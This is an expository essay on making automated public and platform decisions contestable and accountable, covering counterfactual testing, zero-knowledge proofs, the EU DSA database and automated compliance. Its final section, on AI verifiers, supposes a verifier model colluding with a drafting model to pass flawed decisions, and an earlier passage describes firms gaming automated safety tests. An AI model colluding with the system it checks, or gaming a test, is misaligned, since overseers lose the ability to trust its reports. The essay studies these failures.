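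Judges seldom question officials about their thinking and mostly examine the procedure and the documents. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sees a long historical pattern in which agencies became too complex for courts to follow, so courts checked procedure instead of overseeing substance. A proof that an agency followed the rules could be the next step in that direction.

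Arvind Salem, in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, replies that courts accept this compromise for people because they have no choice, but agencies can choose not to use AI. He adds that officials swear an oath, that the law protects those who speak out, and that freedom of information laws discourage misrepresentation, but that none of these safeguards applies to AI.

The last of these points is weaker than it looks. Democracy Forward obtained the SweetREX instructions through freedom of information requests, and the ChatGPT prompts came out in litigation. Ascher says such plain evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases. A person who cancelled grants for the same reason might have left no trace of it. An agency that keeps its prompts and drafts, and publishes commitments to them, could give a court better evidence of how it reached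 a decision than most officials do.

Courts don't always accept bad reasons from humans either. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the Secretary of Commerce's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada warned that reasons which repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and announce a conclusion will rarely be adequate.

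Even reasons written after a decision are useful, because other people can test them against the evidence and hold the agency to them in the next case. If so, the objection is a much better argument for AI-written reasons that officials have checked and can defend than for a proof that nobody can read. Officials have always signed text that others drafted. In Vavilov's case, the official relied on a junior analyst's report. The Supreme Court of Canada objected to what the analysis left out, not to the official's reliance on it.

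## Can a person challenge a decision with evidence only a machine can check?

People can show that a decision is wrong without understanding how it came about. In 2020 a woman over 55 applied to tutor English online for a company called iTutorGroup, and its software rejected her. The next day she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a later one, and the company offered her an interview. She knew nothing about how the software worked, but the two results were good evidence of age discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US workplace discrimination law, described the episode in its complaint against the company, which settled in 2023 for $365,000.

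A person can also understand a decision without being able to challenge it. If Ms A's council had written "your income is over the limit", she would have understood the refusal but had no way to show that the council had the wrong figure. The file she received doesn't help her understand the refusal, but it might give her evidence.

### Evidence in 168 disputes

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Most were American, and 120 had ended. They concerned jobs, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. For each dispute, he recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant only outputs or general patterns. He counted a challenge as successful if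 it led to a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Of 109 challenges with some access, 101 succeeded, compared with one of 11 without it. That one success came in 2021, when a public outcry and pressure from legislators led California to reverse mass lockouts from a benefits system.

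The quality of the explanation made hardly any difference. Challengers with access to the evidence succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

These figures are weak evidence that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart also coded every case himself. In unclear cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50. If their claim stayed general, he recorded no access. This rule almost guarantees a correlation between recorded access and success, because people with a specific claim tend to have a better case.

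The counts are also uncertain. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still pending, and if half of those succeeded, the 9% would rise to about a third. The text lists a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates among the cases with access, but the appendix lists it among those without.

All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart argues that Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, defeated these claims however good the evidence was. He concludes that a challenger must first obtain evidence and then find a law that recognises the claim. The distinction between these requirements is sound, but the six cases illustrate it badly. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled on the complaint alone, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, and it relied on the law about aiding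 terrorism, not Section 230.

Stewart's list of the ways in which a challenge can fail is more useful than his percentages.

1. Opacity: the person doesn't know why the decision went against them.
2. Explanation without evidence: they know the stated reason but cannot test it.
3. Evidence without a forum: they have evidence but nobody to take it to.
4. A forum without standards: reviewers can decide however they like.
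5. Standards without remedies: the person wins and nothing changes.

He found that the second problem was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 disputes. Ms A's combination is not on the list. Her file gives her evidence but no explanation, and all the evidence supports the council. By Stewart's definitions she has no access, because she can see neither the record nor the rule.

### A right to ask "what if?"

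Stewart proposes a right to do what the tutor did. Anyone who receives an adverse decision could ask, within 30 days, to test the system that made it. They would enter altered details on a separate test page and see whether the result changed. The organisation would have to keep the version that made the decision, and if it had not, the reviewer would presume in the person's favour. The person would see scores but not the model's internals.

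In his invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42, when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Changing her name to Michael Gordon gives 0.58, still below the pass mark. She could appeal if a change took her score across the pass mark, as the new graduation year does, or moved her more than 15 places in a ranking of 100. The employer would then have to justify the difference. It might have a good answer, so the changed result alone would not decide the appeal.

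It matters that the person chooses the questions, because most systems that offer "what if" explanations let the organisation choose them. The right would help Ms A even if she didn't suspect an error. She could type in her true circumstances, £310 a week and no lodger, and the answer would be "grant". Since the council had refused her, she would know that its record of her must be wrong.

Stewart's main worry about organisations is that they will cheat by running a fairer model on the test page than on real applicants. A machine-checkable explanation would help the challenger here, because the council could prove that each test answer came from the same rule as the refusal, just as it could for a letter of reasons. A tribunal could then use the answer without seeing the rule, as long as it understood the sentence "this rule grants the claim if there is no lodger".

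The other risk is that people will use the tests to work out how to fool the system. Stewart proposes allowing at most 50 questions, which he estimates would cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical model with 10 to 50 inputs. But 50 questions are more than enough to find the council's income limit. For systems that detect fraud, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests and pass on a summary. The council would very likely argue that its rule counts as fraud detection.

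### Why standard explanations make weak evidence

Two papers from 2026 ask how far the usual explanations help a person who believes a decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate two kinds of mistake. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, the decision is normatively wrong, although perhaps nobody could have known. The bank can also misjudge what a person's data imply. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with data x repays, and τ the bank's chosen cut-off. The bank should lend if

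p(x) > τ

and a refusal is epistemically wrong if the person's true data meet this condition. The bank doesn't know p and has to use a model's estimate of it, applied to a record that may contain errors.

Suppose the bank refuses Mr B and tells him that he would have got the loan with £1 more income. He objects that two people who differ by £1 should get the same answer. Even if he is right, he has shown only that one of the two answers is wrong, and it may be that the bank should also refuse the person with £1 more. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME, which lists influential features, and for Anchors, which finds conditions that are enough to fix the model's answer. Combined with sound intuitions about how lending should work, these explanations can reveal an error somewhere near the person's case. But most models make some errors, so this is not enough to overturn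 the decision.

They recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices give models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse Mr B while 30 accept him. Whichever answer is right, the models that give the other one are wrong, so

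P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about Mr B) ≥ min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

If the bank has no reason to prefer the model it used, it has to admit at least a 30% chance of error. That seems a good reason to review the decision, but hardly a reason to reverse it automatically. This evidence doesn't help Ms A, because people wrote her council's rule and there is only one version of it.

Wrong data are a stronger ground for a challenge. If Ms A can prove her true circumstances, and the council's own rule grants the claim on those facts, the council can defend the refusal only by saying that its rule is bad. Software can check the test result, which shows that the error affected the decision. But she would need ordinary evidence, such as the lodger's new tenancy agreement, to prove that he had left.

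The third kind is relevant evidence that the system never considered. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce dated drafts. No proof about the software's calculation could refute this evidence, because the drafts concern something outside that calculation.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They ask only whether an explanation gives someone enough to demand a review, and the right "what if" statement can be powerful for that purpose. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, missed out on low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. Being told "With a better test score you would have had an interview" would have helped him build a case. But an employer has every reason to tell him instead, "With a PhD you would have had an interview", which might be equally true but would not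 help him.

A fixed list of questions would not solve this. A system might reject a candidate who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a man of her own race. Ten characteristics that an employer may not use can be changed in 1,023 combinations, far more than Stewart's 50 questions would cover. Huang and Grote therefore want people to ask several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the system. They compare a person who cannot say which facts matter to a patient who cannot explain a headache until a doctor asks the right question.

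For errors in the data, however, they think "what if" statements are inefficient and recommend asking people to confirm their records instead. The council could do this for Ms A by opening its commitment to her record.

### A proof in place of a trade secret

Sometimes the evidence a person needs is a program that its owner refuses to show. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the owner prove the relevant facts about the program without revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the paper's five authors, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in 1985.

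Their main example is the Forensic Statistical Tool, software that New York City's medical examiner built to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. A state commission approved it, and prosecutors began using its results in 2011. The examiner's office called the program proprietary and would not let defence experts read or run it. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code to the defence under a protective order. The defence's expert found a function that sometimes discarded data without alerting the user, and argued that someone had added it after the tests on which the approval was based, casting doubt on thousands of cases.

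Bamberger and colleagues see no good reason for the secrecy in that case, but they suggest the following procedure for a similar program that really needs secrecy.

1. The regulator writes down the approved algorithm A, adds a statement of approval and signs the document digitally.
2. The prosecution runs the program on the DNA data D and gets a result T.
3. It gives the court a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a document with the regulator's valid signature, and that the algorithm in that document satisfies A(D) = T.
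4. The court and the defendant each run a checker on the proof.

If the medical examiner's office had added the function after approval, as the expert believed, it could not have produced this proof with the altered program. The defence would have found out in the first case, not five years later. But if the function was already in the version the regulator signed, every proof would have been valid.

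The regulator must also decide how precisely to describe the algorithm. If it signs one exact program for one type of computer, every repair needs a new approval. A looser description lets staff make small changes without new approval, but one of them may turn out to matter.

Bamberger and colleagues give five criteria for deciding whether to use proofs instead of disclosure, and each has a good and a bad side.

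| Criterion | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better enforcement | Nobody can leak a secret they have never seen | Some leaks that the law tolerates are useful to the public |
| Technological self-reliance | Owners can protect secrets beyond what the law provides | Auditors and opponents lose the chance to notice things by accident |
| Efficiency | Proofs may cost less than blacking out documents or suing over leaks | Cheap secrecy encourages people to hide more than they need to |
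| Stickiness | Nobody can quietly change the program or the question later | Early mistakes become harder to correct |
| Specificity | Officials must define exactly what they approved | Somebody must turn a vague standard, such as "unbiased", into an exact test |

### Who chooses the question?

In this procedure the regulator chooses the statement, the prosecution proves it, and the defendant can only confirm that the proof is valid. It is fairer when two companies are in dispute. Suppose one accuses the other of stealing its customer list. Both know that the number of shared names matters, and both have lawyers to argue about how to count them. They can then prove the number without showing each other their lists.

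A criminal defendant could in principle ask a different question, such as whether the program used all the data from the sample. Because the signature fixes the algorithm, a court could order the prosecution to prove that it did. If the program had discarded some data, no valid proof would exist. Bamberger and colleagues allow for further questions of this kind, but warn that each answer reveals a little more and that the answers together may reveal too much.

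It is harder for a challenger to know what to ask. The defence's expert asked about discarded data only after reading the code and finding the function. An expert given only valid proofs would have had no reason to suspect it. Permission to run the program might have helped, since an expert could have tested it on mixtures of known DNA and noticed odd results. When the stakes are as high as prison, a proof is a useful supplement to an opposing expert's review of the code under a protective order, but it should not replace that review.

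### Software on the claimant's side

Ms A's nephew used a program that could only check a proof. An AI agent working for her could also obtain the random number that opens the commitment to her record, read the record, and ask her whether her lodger still lives with her. If she said no, it could run a test without his payments, save the result and draft the appeal.

In this sequence Ms A only answers a question about her own home and approves a letter. She doesn't need to understand the proof, the rule or even the original refusal. Representatives already sometimes hold evidence that the person they represent cannot examine, as when lawyers receive documents under protective orders that bar their clients from seeing them. Under the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Ms A would still be entitled to an explanation that she could understand herself.

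American patients have begun to use AI to appeal health insurance denials (Semuels, 2026, *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*). More patients could appeal. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21% said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care for them or a family member. Only about half of those had appealed. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers in 2025, in which patients won roughly half of their appeals against refusals to approve treatment in advance.

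These are success rates for appeals in general, so they don't show that AI improves a patient's chances. If AI does help, it may make the most difference to people who would otherwise never appeal, although their cases may be weaker on average. Patients seldom need to explain the insurer's software in their appeals. In Unell's example, an insurer insists on an X-ray before an MRI scan, and the patient's AI reuses the wording from a California regulator's decision to overturn the same demand.

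An agent can stand in for Ms A only if it has the record and a way to test the rule. Without them, it would know no more than her nephew did. Patients who sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm connected with care after a hospital stay, had to rely on a court to get evidence. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm. Few people with a dispute over housing benefit could go to court for evidence.

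The agent must also be competent, which a claimant is badly placed to judge. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its product's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. An agent for Ms A would have to get benefit law and appeal deadlines right and, above all, ask about the lodger, which is the case worker's skill that Huang and Grote describe.

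Finally, the agent must act in her interest. If the council supplied it free, it might nudge her towards accepting the refusal, and she could not tell. Stewart's licensed representatives would owe duties like a lawyer's and face professional sanctions for misusing what they learned. Such sanctions would not deter a program, so these duties would have to bind the company or charity that runs it. Stewart also proposes publicly funded testing services, with trained staff in places such as libraries, for people without a relative to help them.

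Such a service would have an advantage over any single claimant because it would see many files. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI systems and distinguished individual from collective challenges. If 40 of the service's clients had lodgers on their records who had moved out months earlier, the service could argue that the council's record-keeping was at fault, a complaint Ms A could not make from her own file.

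## Do machine-readable accounts let regulators hold institutions to account?

A regulator could learn far more than an advice service does from its clients' files. It could order the council to hand over every refusal in a form software can search, and could then count those that depend on a lodger. It could also demand an explanation and punish the council for a bad one. In Bovens's model, accountability starts with information, which software can deliver. The European Union's database of content moderation decisions, probably the largest collection of machine-readable reasons, is the best place to see how far software helps with questions, judgment and consequences.

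### Two copies of every reason

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms explain each removal or restriction to both the user and the public. Article 17 entitles the user to a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover what the platform did, the facts, any use of automation, the law or contract term behind the decision, and how to appeal. Article 24(5) obliges the platform to remove personal data from the statement and send a copy "without undue delay" to a machine-readable public database. The European Commission runs the database and intends it to let outsiders scrutinise these decisions almost as they happen.

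Suppose Mr B posts a photograph of his bruised arm and a platform removes it as violent content. The platform sends him a message giving its reason, and sends the Commission a row of codes for things like "image", "violence" and "detected automatically". The row contains no name, link or photograph, which protects Mr B's privacy, but nobody can judge from the row alone whether the platform was right. An outsider also can't confirm that the platform gave Mr B and the Commission the same reason. The platform could make this easy to check by telling Mr B the reference number of his row.

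### What software found by comparing accounts

In one of the first large studies, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements that 15 platforms sent in November 2023. The platforms based most of their decisions on their own terms rather than on law, and they rarely gave the language of the post. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) covers 439 million statements that eight large social media platforms sent over four months from September 2023. The platforms applied 99% of these decisions uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. X stood out for describing all its moderation as manual, although its own transparency reports mentioned automated tools.

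Those reports are a second account of the same conduct. The DSA requires platforms to publish them regularly, with totals instead of individual decisions. For the second half of 2025, the Commission imposed common machine-readable templates so that software could compare the reports with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for the same eight platforms and 630 million statements. The table gives the paper's counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and the two columns should match.

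| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
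| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions on users' content as it sent to the database. X sent only about 220,000 statements in total. Nearly all of them concerned "synthetic media", and X claimed to have handled practically all of them without automation on the day the content appeared. It sent almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period, and afterwards its statements typically arrived a month late. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated.

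The database accepted all these statements because each was in the right format. Researchers found the errors only when they compared millions of rows with another account, which nobody could have done with letters on paper.

But a contradiction shows only that at least one account is wrong, and agreement doesn't show that either is right. If Facebook drew both sets of figures from the same faulty log, they would match. X's reports were among the best of the eight and its database entries were the worst, so Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams produce them. If X put one team in charge of both, the contradictions would disappear whether or not the figures became accurate.

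Some oddities may not be errors. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches. Both figures could be right. If only ten posts in 1,000 break the rules, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Someone has to ask YouTube whether its software misses nearly all rule-breaking content or whether it calculated recall differently from the other platforms.

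### What the database has no field for

The platform's choice of codes limits what a regulator can find out. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, searched 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 for signs that platforms had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections. They found no clear shift, but they couldn't tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the changes didn't show up in the data. TikTok, for example, gave only generic reasons when it suspended a mass of accounts on 10 May. They could confidently link only one of the spikes they examined to the elections. It came in September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments, and the link was visible only because LinkedIn chose the specific code for harm to civic discourse or elections instead of a vaguer one.

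In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) used 3.52 billion statements from 20 months to judge the database against its three official aims: transparency, scrutiny of decisions, and monitoring the spread of illegal content. They concluded that it falls short of these aims, partly because of design choices that would hinder them even if every entry were accurate.

One of those gaps is that the database can't record the outcome of an appeal, as Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. If the platform apologises to Mr B and restores his photograph, the row still describes a justified removal. The database also has no information about effects on people. Tech Policy Press's *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* argues that even complete platform data would show what a system did but not how it affected people, although the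 DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of such effects.

People with access to a company's internal records can check more than the public files allow. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and Zornetta read the reports, mostly from 2024, on 19 of them. Zalando's auditors applied the retailer's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published, which no comparison of public files could have shown. LinkedIn's auditors reached no conclusion about its basic transparency report because the company had not documented the systems that produced the figures.

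The auditors were not always stricter than the outsiders, however. They found that X complied with its duty to send statements to the database, but an earlier study by Trujillo and colleagues, summarised by Papaevangelou and Votta, had found that X sent 466,000 statements for a period in which it reported more than two million actions. The auditors may have applied a narrower test. Because the data were public, people X did not pay could at least question the auditors' finding.

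### From a discrepancy to a fine

The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). It had opened the proceedings almost two years earlier (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X had misled users with the blue tick it sells, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned statements of reasons.

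Two of the three breaches were failures to give outsiders usable information, so the Commission was punishing X more for failing to provide accounts than for misconduct that an account had proved. Penalties based on the contents of the database are harder to find. The Commission may still have used the database to decide whom to investigate, since it doesn't have to explain in a final decision how the investigation began.

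Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that regulators examine how a decision-maker's errors are distributed. If wrong refusals far outnumber wrong approvals, or fall mainly on one social group, the law would presume that the decision-maker must disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern. Ms A's council could publish its error rates without revealing its rule, so it could hardly cite fraud as a reason to withhold them.

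It is sensible for software to find the pattern and for people with legal powers to ask about it. The DSA database can't currently support the test, because it doesn't record which decisions were wrong. But the same approach would work for discrepancies between a platform's two accounts, and a platform whose accounts differ by a factor of 176 would have to explain why.

### Overseeing surveillance that must stay secret

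The Commission knows the law it enforces, and platforms publish their terms. Surveillance is harder to oversee because the public may see neither the decisions nor the rules. American judges approve many orders for private communications data under seal, and companies that hand over the data are often forbidden to tell their customers.

Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed a cryptographic answer in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017). Much as Ms A's council did, an agency would make commitments to its secret rule and to every record, and produce zero-knowledge proofs that the records comply. It would post the commitments and proofs on a public ledger that nobody can backdate. In one version, an agency that broke a rule would have to pay a fee, but the record would stay secret.

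Frankle, Park, Goldwasser and colleagues designed a system called AUDIT for the American federal courts, described in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). A judge had suggested publishing a cover sheet with a few details of each sealed order. AUDIT serves a similar purpose but discloses less.

1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger.
2. Investigators send the order to a company and post a commitment to their request.
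3. The company hands over data and posts a commitment to its response.
4. They add zero-knowledge proofs that these steps fit together, for example that the request stayed within the order.

AUDIT also produces statistics through secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from numbers they keep secret from one another. Suppose three judges approved 12, 30 and 7 orders. Each judge splits their number into three random parts, with sums wrapping round at 1,000 as before, and sends one part to each of three appeal courts.

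| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 12 orders | 640 | 205 | 167 |
| Judge with 30 orders | 311 | 498 | 221 |
| Judge with 7 orders | 90 | 777 | 140 |
| Total, wrapped | 41 | 480 | 528 |

The courts publish only their totals, which add up to 1,049 and wrap round to 49, the true number of orders. No court can work out a judge's number from the parts it received. The researchers' tests indicated that the method was fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

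With such a system, the public could verify when an agency made each record, whether requests matched orders, and how many orders the courts approved. It could not detect surveillance that everyone involved kept off the ledger, tell whether a judge had good grounds for an order, or assess the content of a secret rule.

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows both the value and the limits of proving compliance. From 2006 a secret court let the agency collect these records in bulk, under a reading of the law that the public did not know. Analysts could search them only for numbers that met a standard of suspicion. In 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been checking new records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had been approved under that standard. A duty to prove that each search complied might have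 exposed this much sooner. But the public learned of the bulk collection only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. Two years later, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, an appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the collection, so even valid proofs that every search followed the secret rule would not have shown that the programme was lawful.

### When AI does the compliance work

So far people have had to build the systems that produce these accounts. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over much of the work. These systems could test other AI models, compile transparency reports, watch for security incidents and correspond with regulators. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) goes further, arguing that manual methods will soon be unable to cope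 with AI regulation at all.

O'Keefe and Frazier generally stand on opposite sides of the debate about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance makes the choice less painful. Their main proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a bill that penalises unauthorised exports of certain AI models. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that substantially help a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. At present it takes expensive human experts to find out whether a model does that. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists which

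- can tell whether the law covers a model, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives,
- is available to every firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model, and
- produces an easily interpretable summary for human review.

The figures are only illustrations, but they show why the last condition matters. Suppose firms submit 1,000 models, of which five are dangerous. A test that just meets the standard would probably catch all five, but it would also flag about ten safe ones. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, and someone would have to read the summaries to tell which ones were right.

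The error rates are also averages, and a dishonest firm could exploit this. If it trained 100 variants of a dangerous model and each had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The tests would cost at most $1 million. Variants of one model would tend to fail together, so the real chance might be lower, but a firm that had studied the test could do better than random attempts. O'Keefe and Frazier mention that a malicious developer could do something worse and use the test as a training signal to make a model better at engineering pathogens.

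They also acknowledge that the trigger could come too late. AI might create a danger before it can test for it. A legislature that adopts such a clause accepts that risk in return for lower costs.

The second proposal gives the software's work legal weight. A firm that properly uses an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume that it complied unless someone proves otherwise. A statute could even treat use of the system as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence claims. The firm would lose this protection if it gave the system misleading information. The weaker versions seem much safer than conclusive evidence, which would make the software's finding final on the point in dispute. Under a presumption, an injured person could still show that the system was wrong.

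The third idea is to automate the regulator as well. Its AI could draft many versions of a rule, analyse the comments that companies' AI systems send in, and answer their requests for guidance almost instantly. Companies might be more candid if no official read their disclosures unless a dispute arose. That would help a company find out whether its plans are lawful, but it would be a poor way to detect past wrongdoing, because officials could not become suspicious about disclosures they never saw. O'Keefe and Frazier say that many governance tasks should remain exclusively human, though they do not list them.

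### Compliance as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations learn to produce whatever auditors check, and that auditors increasingly check systems of control rather than the work itself. The checking can then reassure everyone without revealing much. Kaushal and colleagues similarly worried that platforms might use the DSA database for "performative compliance".

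The evidence since then gives them some support. Researchers noticed X's implausible claims about manual moderation within months of the database's launch, and X was still making them in late 2025. But the Commission's common templates address a long-standing complaint from researchers, and they allowed the most revealing comparison. Its results were too embarrassing for the reporting to be a pure ritual.

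Cheap automation could make compliance more of a ritual. An employee who writes a compliance report by hand has to find out what the company does, and may be alarmed by it. If one AI system writes the report and another reads it, the company can meet its legal duty without anyone there or at the regulator learning anything. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects the cost of compliance to fall almost to nothing, and warns that legislators may respond with rules too complex for people to understand. The duties most worth keeping may be the ones he says resist automation by definition, such as a requirement that a company's board scrutinise a decision or that the company consult its users.

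Trujillo and colleagues want software to check every transparency report against the official template before publication. This would catch mistakes like TikTok's use of country codes where the template asked for languages, but not a platform's use of its own definition of "automated". To catch that, officials would have to check a random sample of entries against the posts, the messages to users and the results of any appeals. The DSA already lets the Commission demand such information from the largest platforms.

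Regulators may also need codes less than they used to. Ohm describes a German copyright case about a rule that lets owners forbid certain automated copying in "machine readable" form. A trial court in Hamburg accepted the owners' ordinary English terms of service as machine-readable because language models can now understand them. On that reasoning, a platform could send the Commission the same message it sent Mr B, with his personal details removed, and a language model could sort the messages into categories. The platform could no longer tell Mr B one thing and the Commission another, or hide a decision behind a vague code. But the Commission would depend on a model's reading of millions of messages, and the companies writing them would have an incentive to learn what the model overlooks.

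## How do AI verifiers fail, and can they collude with what they check?

A fixed checker can't weigh a doctor's letter, so an institution that wants software to check its judgment in individual cases has to use a trained model. Suppose Ms A applies to her council for a discretionary hardship payment. One language model reads her file and drafts a refusal that relies mainly on her lodger's payments, although bank statements in the file show that those payments stopped in the spring. A second model, the AI verifier, compares the draft with the file and approves it. No official reads the draft or the file.

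This could have happened in several ways. The verifier may have overlooked the bank statements for the same reason the first model did. It may have stopped examining the evidence because nearly all of the thousands of earlier drafts it learned from were sound, so approving was usually right. Or the two models may be working together to get drafts past the check. The council sees only the word "approved" in each case, but a fix for one of these failures may not fix the others.

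### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models often make the same mistake, which weakens the usual argument for a second model, that models from different companies will go wrong in different places. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. One of their data sets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

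A model that judges answers by comparing them with its own will pass some wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they counted wrong answers as right when they had given the same ones. The judges underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

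The council might instead ask ten models and follow the majority. How much this helps depends on how far their errors overlap. Count a judge's error on a case as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of each judge's errors and r the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average error of n judges then has the variance

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

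Inside the first square bracket, nσ² comes from the judges taken singly and the rest from the overlap between pairs. The average error of m judges with completely independent errors would have the variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges count as ten if the correlation between them, r, is 0, but as only one if r is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made up of five freely downloadable models with two styles of prompt each. The formula puts the effective number of judges, m, at 10/2.89, or about 3.5. More judges of the same type would add little, because m can't exceed 1/r, which here is about 4.8.

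The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random variation. As Hossain and colleagues point out, it does not predict how often the majority will be right. It also does not mean that four of the judges could replace all ten.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy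 lost to shared errors.

This test counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Those people sometimes disagreed widely, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, a council that treated nine approvals as near-certainty would be badly mistaken.

### What a different model family adds

Buying the verifier from another company helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies tend to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right on 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Among six leading models, those from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with one another.

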